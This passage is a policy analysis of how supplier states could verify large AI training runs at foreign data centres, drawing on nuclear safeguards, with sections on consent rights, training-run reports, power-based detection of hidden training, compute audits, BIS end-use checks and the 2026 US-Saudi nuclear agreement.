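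The criteria would worry developers more, because their main competitors are American. A French company might suspect US officials of delaying its training run to help an American rival, or of passing on what they learned about it. The agreement should therefore list the permitted grounds for refusal. It should require the developer to disclose its ownership, the size and dates of the run, and its plans for storing the weights, but not its training data or method. Officials could also adapt the nuclear "timely warning" test by asking whether they would find out about a change of plan before the model was finished.

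If silence counts as refusal, an understaffed agency could stop a training run simply by failing to reply. BIS has a small budget and could easily build up a backlog. If silence counts as approval, a supplier that mainly wants information loses little, because the developer has already filed the details. The nuclear default is stricter because a mistake there could release enough plutonium for a bomb. A supplier that thought a class of models equally dangerous would want the nuclear default for them, and would have to pay for enough staff to keep delays tolerable.

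### Leased chips, split jobs and quick changes

Data centers often involve several companies, and only some of them know who the final customer is. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a New York Times report about a site in Johor, Malaysia. The building belonged to a Malaysian company, YTL, and a firm called Speedmatrix reportedly ran NVIDIA chips there for the Chinese company Alibaba. A landlord like YTL can see how much power its tenant draws, but the tenant controls the chips and presumably knows the customer.

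A consent right should require whoever assigns chips to customers to request consent, and require the building's landlord to check that its tenant has done so. If the right covered only the landlord, the landlord could truthfully say that it did not know who was using the chips. The remote-access rule partly addresses this by covering indirect access and requiring the owner, the operator or any other party that makes the transfer to obtain a licence. But a landlord that neither owns nor operates the chips might still argue that it has transferred nothing.

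Customers can also split their work across operators. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 750 H100-class chips from each of ten unrelated operators. Each operator provides just under 12 million TPP and needs no licence, but the developer has 7,500 chips in total, nearly ten times the threshold. BIS might argue that the sites become "linked data centers" once the developer connects them for a single training run, but the operators may not know about each other. Slow connections between sites make this kind of training less efficient, but it is still possible because newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer before they exchange results.

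Only the developer, or an office that receives bookings from every operator, can see the total. A host government could run such an office and add up the bookings of each customer and its parent and subsidiaries. That would catch the developer if all ten operators were in Malaysia. If they were in ten countries, the host governments would have to share their figures with the supplier state or with one another.

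The nuclear comparison fails most badly on speed. Japan began building its Rokkasho reprocessing plant in 1993 and still had not opened it three decades later, so the United States had ample time to discuss how Japan would use it. In a data center, an engineer can stop a chatbot and start a training run on the same chips within minutes. Ownership can change just as quickly, and a customer from an unrestricted country becomes restricted on the day a Chinese company buys it.

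No agency could approve such changes one at a time. The agreement could instead attach consent to the booking, which changes less often, and require the operator's scheduling software to hold any job above a certain size until someone enters an approval code. Alternatively, the agreement could let an unapproved job run up to a tenth of the trigger before pausing. At the 50,000-accelerator site, the pause would come about six days into a 59-day run. An operator could alter the software to cheat, so these controls would mainly prevent mistakes and make it harder for an operator to claim afterwards that it had not noticed.

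### Objections from host states and industry

Malaysia's response to the remote-access rule shows how a host government can cooperate without fully accepting the American claim. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on November 18 that data centers should comply. But he wanted Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they applied to services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysia planned to notify its 117 approved data center projects once the United States had officially told it the requirements. If the two governments had had an agreement, they would have settled these questions before the rule took effect.

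When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five related entities on November 24, Malaysia's trade ministry had data centers instructed not to host them, lease them space or provide them services. BIS could not have given that instruction with the same authority.

On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted American conditions on American companies but refused to let those conditions stop Chinese or other investors from serving their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). He was talking about chips that companies produce in Malaysia, so his remarks are weaker evidence of his position on rented computing power than the headline suggests. If he took the same position on data centers, the arrangement would not cover the operators that most concern Washington.

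Malaysia could collect the information under its own law. Days before the American rule appeared, the Malaysian government said it was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Such a law could require every operator, whatever its nationality, to give notice of large training runs, and Malaysia could agree to share the notices with the United States. Anwar might find this easier to defend than an American rule that treats investors differently by country of origin.

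The economic objection is serious for Malaysia. Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, reports that data centers and cloud computing made up 123.5 billion ringgit, or 35.2 percent, of the country's approved investment in the first nine months of 2026. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project thought up to half of the capacity already under contract in South-east Asia "may not happen", but a property consultant in Johor said investors had become more selective and had not left. Others in the industry told Mustaffa that data centers with a broader mix of customers were less exposed. A consent right with conditions that most customers could expect to meet should worry investors less than a rule aimed at excluding some customers, although it would add paperwork for everyone.

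Cloud companies have had $12.58 billion of AI business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name. SemiAnalysis also suggests that Chinese developers may move their training to China and keep only inference abroad. It estimates that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, so some developers may have the hardware to do this. The United States would then know less about their training than it could have learned from a cooperative data center in Johor. Supporters of the rule can reply that training in China will still be slower and more expensive if developers lose access to better chips abroad. That is a good argument for denial, but denial can still reduce what the United States knows about the training.

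Companies also complain about how Washington writes its chip rules. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) objected that the Biden administration had prepared the Diffusion Rule without formally consulting industry and had relied on inaccurate data. Companies could make the same complaint about the remote-access rule, since BIS issued it as an interim final rule, a form that agencies often reserve for emergencies, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. BIS could reply that advance warning would have given companies time to rush chips abroad. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important subjects.

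China objects to the whole approach. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures. The United States can answer that it is setting conditions on its own technology, as nuclear suppliers do. That answer would be more convincing if the host states had agreed to the conditions, though China might then direct some of its countermeasures at those states.

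## Reporting training runs and checking the reports

A consent right gives a supplier state a description of a training run before it starts. The supplier also needs regular reports of what the chips did, so it can find out whether the run went as described and whether customers carried out any undisclosed runs. Nuclear operators have filed similar reports for decades, and inspectors have several ways to check them.

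### What a nuclear operator reports

Reporting starts before a nuclear plant is built, when the host state sends the IAEA "design information" on the plant's layout, the material it will handle and the points where the operator will measure that material. Inspectors use it to decide where to put seals and cameras. States originally had to send it no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, but since 1992 the IAEA has asked for it as soon as a state decides to build. In 2007 Iran announced that it would go back to the 180-day deadline, but the IAEA did not accept the change. Two years later Iran disclosed a partly built enrichment plant at Fordow.

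The operator of a running reactor keeps material accounts and operating records, which show when the operator loaded and removed fuel, how long the reactor ran and at what power. The host state reports changes in the inventory every month. It also gives at least two weeks' notice before anyone packs more than a kilogram of plutonium for export, so that inspectors can check and seal the container.

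Inspectors can use the operating records to estimate how much plutonium a reactor has made. The neutrons that keep the reactor hot also turn uranium-238 into plutonium, so the two quantities rise together. For a reactor that burns natural uranium, a good approximation is

plutonium in grams ≈ 0.9 × thermal power in megawatts × days at full power.

The reactor that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test had a thermal power of 40 megawatts. If it ran at full power for 219 days, or 60 percent of a year, it would have made about 7.9 kg of plutonium, almost one significant quantity.

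The IAEA can check a reactor's power history by measuring the flow and temperature of the cooling water. The spent fuel also provides evidence, because the mixture of isotopes in each rod depends on how long and how intensely the reactor irradiated it. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but samples indicated that it had done so several times. Inspectors wanted to test selected fuel rods to reconstruct the North Korean reactor's history. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel without letting them set those rods aside, which destroyed much of the evidence.

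### What a training report would contain

A supplier state would estimate computation from the chips' speed and running time, much as inspectors estimate plutonium from heat. It would first have to decide who reports what. The data center operator knows which chips it assigned to each customer and for how long, while the customer knows whether it trained a model on them. Both should therefore report, and an office in the host state could compare their figures.

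| Report | Who files it | When | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site description | Operator | Before the chips arrive, and after any large change | Number and type of chips, how they connect, power supply, position of meters |
| Operating log | Operator | Continuously, kept on site | Chips assigned to each job, start and stop times, utilization, electricity |
| Customer totals | Operator | Monthly | Chip-hours and FLOP for each customer, and its ultimate parent |
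| Run report | Customer | Within 30 days of the end of a large run | Dates, total FLOP, number format, who holds the weights |

If the supplier also has a consent right, the customer will already have given notice of the run's planned size and dates, and officials can compare that notice with the report.

The threshold has precedents. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that these rules relied on developers' own figures, and that neither the US nor the EU set up an independent technical way to check them.

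### Counting the computation

Avellar and Grunewald give a formula that a cloud company could apply to each customer:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds in use × number of chips.

Utilization is the chips' average speed while in use, as a share of their peak speed. The H100-class accelerators in the example site each have a peak speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A period of 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds.

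| Chips | Utilization | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 30 percent | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 50,000 | 45 percent | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 760 | 40 percent | 2 × 10^24 |

Both utilization figures are plausible for a large site, and officials who know only the number of chips and the dates can't tell which is right. The two compute totals differ by 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP before rounding, nearly six times the EU threshold, so an operator could hide a large run within that difference.

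The customer in the last row is at about the remote-access rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. It would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The uncertainty about the whole site is as large as about 25 such customers combined.

A report also has to define utilization carefully. NVIDIA's standard utilization reading is the share of time a chip is doing any work. It can be close to 100 percent while the chip performs arithmetic at 30 percent of its peak speed. If an operator has no better measurement, Avellar and Grunewald would let it multiply billed chip-hours by a default utilization or make an estimate from power use. A default is convenient but would hide the difference officials want to see.

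### Why missing computation leaves no gap

An operator who diverts plutonium has to explain the shortfall at the next stocktake. A hidden training run leaves no such shortfall, because unused computation can't be saved for later. An inspector who arrives on Wednesday finds the same 50,000 chips whether they stood idle on Tuesday or trained an undeclared model. The only lasting product is the model, which the developer can copy abroad and delete from the site. Unlike North Korea's fuel rods, the chips keep no physical record of their past use.

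Chip time is the closest thing to a conserved quantity. The site has 108 million chip-hours in 90 days, and its log should assign each one to a customer, the owner's own work, repairs or idle time. To hide a run, the operator has to mislabel some of those hours, which is still easy if the operator writes the log afterwards.

The log therefore has to be made during the training run. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors looking for unauthorised training at a data center would probably need chips that log their own activity. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic, memory use and traffic between chips. But according to Ansari, these counters are meant for debugging and are accessible through firmware, so they offer little protection against a dishonest operator. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip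 controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

In the meantime, a supplier could at least make it hard for operators to rewrite their logs. Each day, the operator would calculate a hash of the log, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and send it to the host state's office. The log could stay on site. If inspectors asked for it a year later, they could recalculate the hash and see whether it matched. A match would not prove that the log was true when the operator wrote it, so the supplier would also need a measurement that the operator doesn't control.

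### How much electricity use can show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check similar to a nuclear material balance. Verifiers would confirm that each declared job used the amount of computation claimed for it. They would then compare the total for all declared jobs with the site's total computation, estimated from power meters or other sensors outside the chips. A large difference would suggest undeclared work.

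The difficulty is estimating computation from electricity use. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy per operation of the A100, the NVIDIA chip that preceded the H100. It ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a 25-fold spread that depended mostly on the number format. Even among 16-bit operations it varied by a factor of two, largely because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others.

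A dishonest operator can exploit this spread. It runs the declared job as economically as possible, lets the verifier believe that the job needed more electricity, and uses the difference for a hidden one. The hidden job also has to fit into the time that the declared job leaves free. As a share of what the chip could do in the declared format, the most that a power reading could fail to exclude is the smaller of

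s × h + b and γ × (1 − h).

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared job takes up, and s is the spread in energy per declared operation divided by the energy of the least energy-intensive hidden operation. The term b allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power, and γ is how many times faster the chip runs the hidden job's number format. For declared 16-bit work and hidden 8-bit work, s is about 2.14, b is about 0.26 and γ is 2. The worst case is when h is 0.42. Both expressions are then about 1.16, so the meter can't rule out a hidden job as large as 116 percent of the chip's full 16-bit capacity.

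This limit favors the cheat because it assumes the hidden job multiplies zeros, which takes little energy but trains nothing. Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that could hide at least 41 percent. The limit falls to 5.9 percent if the verifier has every advantage they considered, including the ability to rerun the declared work under known operating conditions.

These results come from A100s rather than a large cluster of newer chips. If they held for the 50,000-accelerator site, 5.9 percent of its capacity over 90 days would still be 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the EU threshold. A power meter could reveal a large job at a site that its operator had declared entirely idle, but it could not settle a dispute over the size of a declared run.

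### Telling training from other work

The pattern of a site's electricity use over time can reveal more than the total. In a conventional large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so their power use rises and falls in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a meter on the facility's supply can detect this cycle. The cycle speeds up and slows down as conditions change, so the paper uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a changing frequency. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, far more than an ordinary billing meter does.

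Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured much closer to the chip. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current in five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They trained a classifier on these recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work. The most recognisable part of training was the weight update, when the current dips briefly because the step depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

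*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes another approach, which needs no examples of training. The method first records the supply current of a chip, also an H200, while it runs the work the operator declared, and then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. The alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared, which might not be training.

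Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used a classifier to detect hidden training from nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. This required no added equipment. Their data covered 1,404 runs, and they tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier after each round.

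| Measurement | Tested on | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power meter | Simulated data center | At least 96% of five-minute windows caught, with 1% false alarms | 27% of windows caught, but 87% of runs within a day |
| Current probe with classifier | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Current probe compared with declared work | One H200 | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | The same, if the recordings of declared work are sound |
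| Chip's own readings | Nine types of chip, up to eight chips together | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |

The evidence is very new. In April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study that gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. The evidence is also more encouraging than the last column suggests, because disguises slow training. The disguise that best evaded the facility meter varied the amount of work in each step, and the developer needed 93 percent more computation to train an equally good model. At the example site, a 59-day run would take about 114 days. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

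But none of the studies tested a working data center with thousands of chips. The facility-meter results come from a model of such a site's power use, and the researchers had to devise the inference part themselves. They also warn that some kinds of inference have a regular cycle, and that a battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the signal. An operator might install one for an innocent reason, since grid companies also dislike sudden swings in demand. The supplier would then need a second meter on the chips' side of the battery.

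Accuracy may also be lower on current training methods, because Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings did not include reinforcement learning. The disguise they found hardest to detect placed small weight updates between long stretches of inference, and reinforcement learning has similar stretches even when no one is trying to disguise it.

False alarms become a serious problem when many chips are monitored. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate 50,000 chips would produce more than 130,000 alarms a day. Officials could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips departing from their declared work at the same time, as would happen in a large training run. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask for an explanation but does not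 by itself show a violation.

An operator can also easily sabotage the monitor while the verifier is setting it up. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all the training in the hardest test and raised no extra alarms on declared work. It still detected undisguised training, so a simple test with a known training job would not have exposed the sabotage. Inspectors would have to watch the operator make the recordings and later test the monitor with both disguised and undisguised training.

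The best measurement depends on who might be lying. If a customer is deceiving an honest operator, the chips' own readings are cheap and fairly reliable. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several chips, partly because the chips have to exchange data. But a dishonest operator could send BIS old readings from an innocent job, so a supplier that distrusts the operator needs its own meter or probe, and someone to guard it. Baker and colleagues also suggest devices that would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work, but these still need much more development.

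At many sites, detecting training would not be enough. The example data center rents chips to customers who may lawfully train models, so a facility meter would detect training almost every day. The supplier would still need the operator's records to find out whose training it was and how large the run became.

### Audits of what each customer used

Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits" to check those records. A cloud company would collect its allocation logs, bills and utilization readings, and calculate the FLOP that each customer used. It would check the result against the chip-hours it had billed, then report to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. The audits could cover only customers who use more than a certain number of chip-hours per quarter. Cloud companies could share information, as banks do to detect fraud, to catch customers who split a run among several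 of them.

Most of the data needed to report training runs already exists. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into total operations. Bills are harder to falsify than technical logs because the customer and its bank have records of the same payments. But a company that trains a model on its own chips has no such bills. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies might keep the same records for internal work, and a chip agreement should require them to.

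Reporting twice a year is too slow for a supplier that wants warning, since a whole training run could fit between two reports. Monthly totals would match nuclear practice better and should not cost much more if the company already sends monthly bills.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not generally require such audits. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), its January rule on chip sales to China, covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as the H200. BIS previously presumed it would refuse these exports, but now considers each application individually if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

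Several of the conditions concern remote access. The exporter must list certain remote users, describe how the buyer will screen its customers, and confirm that military, military-intelligence and blacklisted users will not get access. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights trained on those chips to any user missing from the application, unless BIS agrees.

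The rule does not require anyone to report a training run, so BIS learns who may use the chips but not when a customer trains a model or how large the model is. It has restricted the transfer of model weights without requiring anyone to tell it that the weights exist. A nuclear supplier would be in a similar position if it kept a right to approve plutonium transfers but never asked how much plutonium the reactors had made. BIS says it will check the exporter's certifications by any method it considers appropriate, which might include asking for usage logs. But it expected the rule to bring in 100 more applications a year and add only 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application, so it probably wasn't planning on detailed technical reports.

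Some reporting may come from operators. G42, one of the two Gulf companies that received approval for large chip purchases in 2025, announced an "Assurance Compute Framework" in February 2026. Avellar and Grunewald say it is still being developed and is meant to make the use of computing power more transparent across Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains. Because G42 wants more American chips, it has good reason to provide information, but also to present its conduct favourably. BIS would learn more if it made the contents of the reports a licence condition and had an outside auditor compare them with the logs.

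### What operators can report without exposing models

No one can work out a model's weights, training data or code from the total FLOP used to train it. Egan and Heim argue that governments can base oversight on usage information without a privacy trade-off, because cloud companies already hold it. Their argument is convincing as long as the information stays with the cloud company. Once it goes to a foreign government, even the size and dates of a run could be sensitive, because a competitor could use them to guess when a new model will appear.

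The host state's office could limit what leaves the country. It would receive the full figures but give the supplier names only for customers who exceed the reporting threshold or have a parent company in a restricted country. For all other customers, the supplier would receive a total for each site. The more detailed job logs, which might reveal project names or the size of a research team, could stay at the data center. Similarly, a state can let IAEA inspectors examine especially sensitive design information on its own premises instead of handing over a copy.

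Physical measurements carry different risks. Rahman and Tajdari's readings show how hard a chip is working, but not its data or the model's weights. A fast current probe might pick up more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who recovered the structure of neural networks, and sometimes their weights, from physical signals. However, the pair's own classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings. A monitoring device could therefore discard most of the detail immediately, classify the work on site, and send out only the result.

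Confirming that a developer described its training run truthfully is harder when the model must stay secret. One method is to start from weights saved during the run, repeat a short stretch of training with the same data, and check whether the new weights match the developer's. Because the verifier's computer needs access to the weights and data, Baker and colleagues suggest using a small cluster that both sides can physically secure, so that neither could secretly copy the model or alter the test. Nobody has yet built such a cluster for this purpose, and researchers still need ways to detect code and data that a developer has designed to pass the test. An agreement signed now would do better to require the run's dates, total FLOP and developer, which officials can check against bills and meters without access to the model.

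## Inspecting the data center

Officials can compare training reports, logs and meter readings from their offices, but someone has to enter the data center to check whether anyone has run a cable around the meter and whether the 50,000 accelerators in the register are really in the building. The host state has to allow these inspections.

### From American inspectors to the IAEA

Early American nuclear agreements usually let the United States inspect what it had supplied. American officials could review a reactor's design, require the operator to keep records, and visit to check the material. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, did this work with its own staff.

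In 1963 Japan and the United States agreed that the IAEA would take over inspecting American-supplied items in Japan. Similar three-way agreements with other partners followed. Host states had good reasons to prefer this arrangement. A country with reactors and fuel from several suppliers might otherwise have had to admit several sets of foreign inspectors, each with its own rules, and some from governments whose companies competed with the host's own. Suppliers saved money, and third countries found an international inspector's findings more believable than a supplier's assurance about its own customer. After the NPT took effect in 1970, members without nuclear weapons had to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, so separate American inspections would mostly have duplicated the IAEA's.

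American visits to Israel's Dimona reactor show that inspection by a friendly government can fail. France had built the reactor, but the United States persuaded Israel to admit American scientists, who went about once a year for most of the 1960s. Israel limited what they could see, and they never found the reprocessing plant under the site. The United States had many other interests in Israel, which probably made it less willing to insist on better access.

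Suppliers did keep a right to resume oversight themselves. Section 123 requires safeguards to continue for as long as the partner controls the material, so many American agreements require the two governments to arrange equivalent safeguards if the IAEA stops applying its own. Some also let the United States review designs, demand records and send inspectors who make their own measurements. These rights are suspended while the IAEA applies safeguards. The agreement with India is weaker because it requires the two governments only to consult and agree on suitable measures, and India could refuse to agree to any.

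Chip exporters have no equivalent of the IAEA to carry out inspections, so a supplier would have to begin by inspecting data centers itself, as the United States did with its nuclear exports in the 1950s. An agreement could give the supplier the right to inspect, then suspend that right once both governments accept another inspector.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was under IAEA safeguards throughout the 1980s. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year, checked the fuel for its French and Soviet research reactors, and found none missing. They did not routinely enter other buildings at the centre, some of which housed secret enrichment work. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large weapons programme, including enrichment plants that Iraq had never declared.

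Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure partly to the IAEA's reliance on mechanical checks of known facilities. The agency later began using a broader range of information to assess each state's nuclear activities as a whole. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit places that hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, and investigate evidence of undeclared activity elsewhere. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), 144 states and Euratom have ratified additional protocols. The IAEA could already ask for a "special inspection" outside declared sites, but it has very rarely done so.

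Inspectors who visited only registered data centers could make the same mistake. Every accelerator in the register might be in place while the host trained a model in another building on smuggled or domestically made chips. To know where else to look, the supplier would need other evidence, such as customs records, satellite images and electricity demand. A hidden site with 50,000 H100-class accelerators would draw at least 35 megawatts, which the grid operator would notice. But a site with 760, the number that reaches the remote-access rule's threshold, would draw only about half a megawatt and would fit in an ordinary factory or office building.

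### The American agreement with Saudi Arabia

The newest Section 123 agreement has revived the argument about declared sites. The American and Saudi energy ministers signed it on July 20 and 22, 2026, along with a bilateral safeguards agreement. President Trump sent both to Congress on August 24.

American administrations since George W. Bush's have required nuclear partners to adopt the Additional Protocol, according to Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*. Argentina and Brazil are the only current partners that have not adopted it, and they have their own regional inspection system. Saudi Arabia refused the protocol for years. The Trump administration dropped the demand and negotiated the bilateral safeguards agreement instead. It had first sent Congress a report in November 2025 to justify the omission, as a law passed for fiscal year 2020 requires.

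These are the main terms of the safeguards agreement, as the Arms Control Association describes them:

| Subject | What Saudi Arabia must accept |
|---|---|
| Covered sites | It lists the sites of US-Saudi nuclear cooperation. Any enrichment, conversion, fuel fabrication or reprocessing under the main agreement must take place at one of them |
| Buildings | It describes the use, contents and activities of each building where the cooperation takes place |
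| Trade records | It reports nuclear imports from the United States, where they are, and exports of covered material |
| Plans | It submits a ten-year plan for its nuclear fuel activities |
| Deadlines | It makes its first declaration within 180 days and updates it yearly |
| Inspections | It admits inspectors to a covered site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there |
| Samples | It helps inspectors take environmental samples at specific locations |

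The IAEA would carry out the inspections and decide how often to visit, though it must keep visits to the minimum that the agreement's purpose requires. The declarations also go to the IAEA, whose Board of Governors has to approve the arrangement before any nuclear cooperation can begin. Menton notes that the public text is unclear about who will pay for the extra work. The text provides for reimbursing the agency, but says only that the two governments "may contribute".

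Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the two agreements together "uphold the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation" (U.S. Department of Energy, *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). In its November 2025 report, the administration argued that American involvement would make the Saudi programme more transparent and reduce the risk of proliferation. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the deal would add layers of "very stringent verification".

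Independent experts disagree about the safeguards. One contributor to *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, a collection of views from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, finds the core elements of the Additional Protocol in the agreement and considers the remaining concerns manageable. This contributor also thinks Washington has an effective veto over Saudi enrichment, partly because the deal ties Saudi Arabia to American companies. Another contributor points out that inspectors could not go outside declared locations, so the IAEA could never conclude that Saudi Arabia had no undeclared nuclear activities. This contributor also argues that the extra safeguards depend heavily on Saudi Arabia having no other supplier, because they apply only where American technology or material is involved.

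In *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for stricter nuclear controls, objects that the IAEA would have no assured access to undeclared sites, uranium mines and mills, or centrifuge research that does not use nuclear material. The IAEA also could not take samples across a wide area to look for traces of secret work. If a visit to a covered site leaves a question open, the two governments promise only to consult the IAEA immediately about how to resolve it. The group considers these limits especially risky because Saudi leaders have said they would seek a bomb if Iran obtained one, and the agreement provides for a two-year study that could lead to enrichment in Saudi Arabia.

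The critics are right about the gap. The 24-hour and two-hour notice periods are the same as in the Additional Protocol, but they apply to far fewer places. Saudi Arabia already has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so the IAEA could inspect the nuclear material at American-built reactors even without the new text. The new text adds fuller descriptions and quicker access at covered sites, which is worthwhile but much less than the administration's language suggests. How much the gap matters depends on whether Saudi Arabia builds anything outside the American programme. The details of its commitment to American suppliers are reportedly in one of two confidential side letters, so outsiders can't judge how firm that commitment is.

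On December 1, the sponsors of a Senate resolution to block the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement expected a vote within days. Zengerle (2026) thought the resolution unlikely to pass both houses, and Trump could veto it if it did (*US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*). Two days later, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicted that the agreement would take effect later in the month. If the review period were still running when this Congress ended, it would have to start again under the new one, in which Democrats will control both houses. Trump has added to the uncertainty by saying that approval depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. This demand does not appear in the agreement, and Davenport (2026) reported that Saudi Arabia had not responded to it (*Trump Adds Conditions to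 U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*).

A chip exporter might find the covered-site approach attractive, because a host will more readily open buildings full of American chips than its whole computing industry. It also suits a supplier that only wants to know how its own chips are used. But accelerators are much easier to move than reactors, so inspectors should have the right to visit any building where the supplier has evidence that one of its chips is running, whether or not the host has listed it.

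### How BIS checks goods abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already sends officials abroad to check on American goods. In a pre-licence check, they visit a proposed buyer to see whether it is a real business with a plausible need for the goods. In a post-shipment verification, they visit after delivery to see whether the goods arrived and how the buyer is using them. BIS calls both kinds of visit end-use checks. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises them, and data centers that become validated end users must also accept on-site reviews.

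BIS also needs the host government to at least tolerate these visits, and some governments insist on more. China's commerce ministry arranges and attends the checks there under a 2004 understanding, so the buyer has plenty of warning.

BIS can penalise the company when a government blocks a check. Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, the government has 60 days to allow the check. After that, BIS may put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exporting American goods to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS may move the company to the Entity List, which usually means exporters need a licence and will probably not get one. This gave China a reason to cooperate, and BIS removed more than 20 Chinese companies from the Unverified List that December after completing checks on them. The threat works best on companies that still want American goods, which for now includes nearly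 anyone with a large AI data center.

BIS has few people for this work. In the early 2020s it had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and only one covered South-east Asia and Australasia. With help from embassy staff and visiting agents, BIS carried out about 1,000 to 1,500 checks in a typical year. These covered every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts, so only some involved chips. BIS had a budget of $191 million in fiscal year 2024, and the administration has requested $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald do not expect even that to close the gap between the agency's resources and its responsibilities.

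Many of these visits are also too simple for a data center. An official can see in an hour whether a machine tool is on the factory floor, but rows of servers look much the same whether they hold 40,000 working accelerators or 50,000. Avellar and Grunewald discuss a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. It alleges that inspectors saw substitute equipment in place of servers that had already gone to China. Inspectors should therefore count the machines, test a sample of them, and confirm who is showing them around.

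### An inspection clause for a data center

An inspector can't see a training run by looking at a rack. The point of the visit is to check the things on which the other evidence depends: that the chips are genuine, that the meter measures all the power they use, and that the log on the operator's computer is the one the host's office knows about. The supplier and the host could agree on something like this:

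| Term | Possible clause |
|---|---|
| Who enters | Two to four inspectors from an agreed list, with an escort from the host government. The host may reject a person, but only before adding them to the list |
| Notice | 24 hours for the site, two hours for any other room once inspectors are there |
| Number of visits | Up to four routine visits a year, and more after an unexplained discrepancy |
| Equipment | Inspectors may test any registered chip and examine meters, seals, power lines and the cables between servers |
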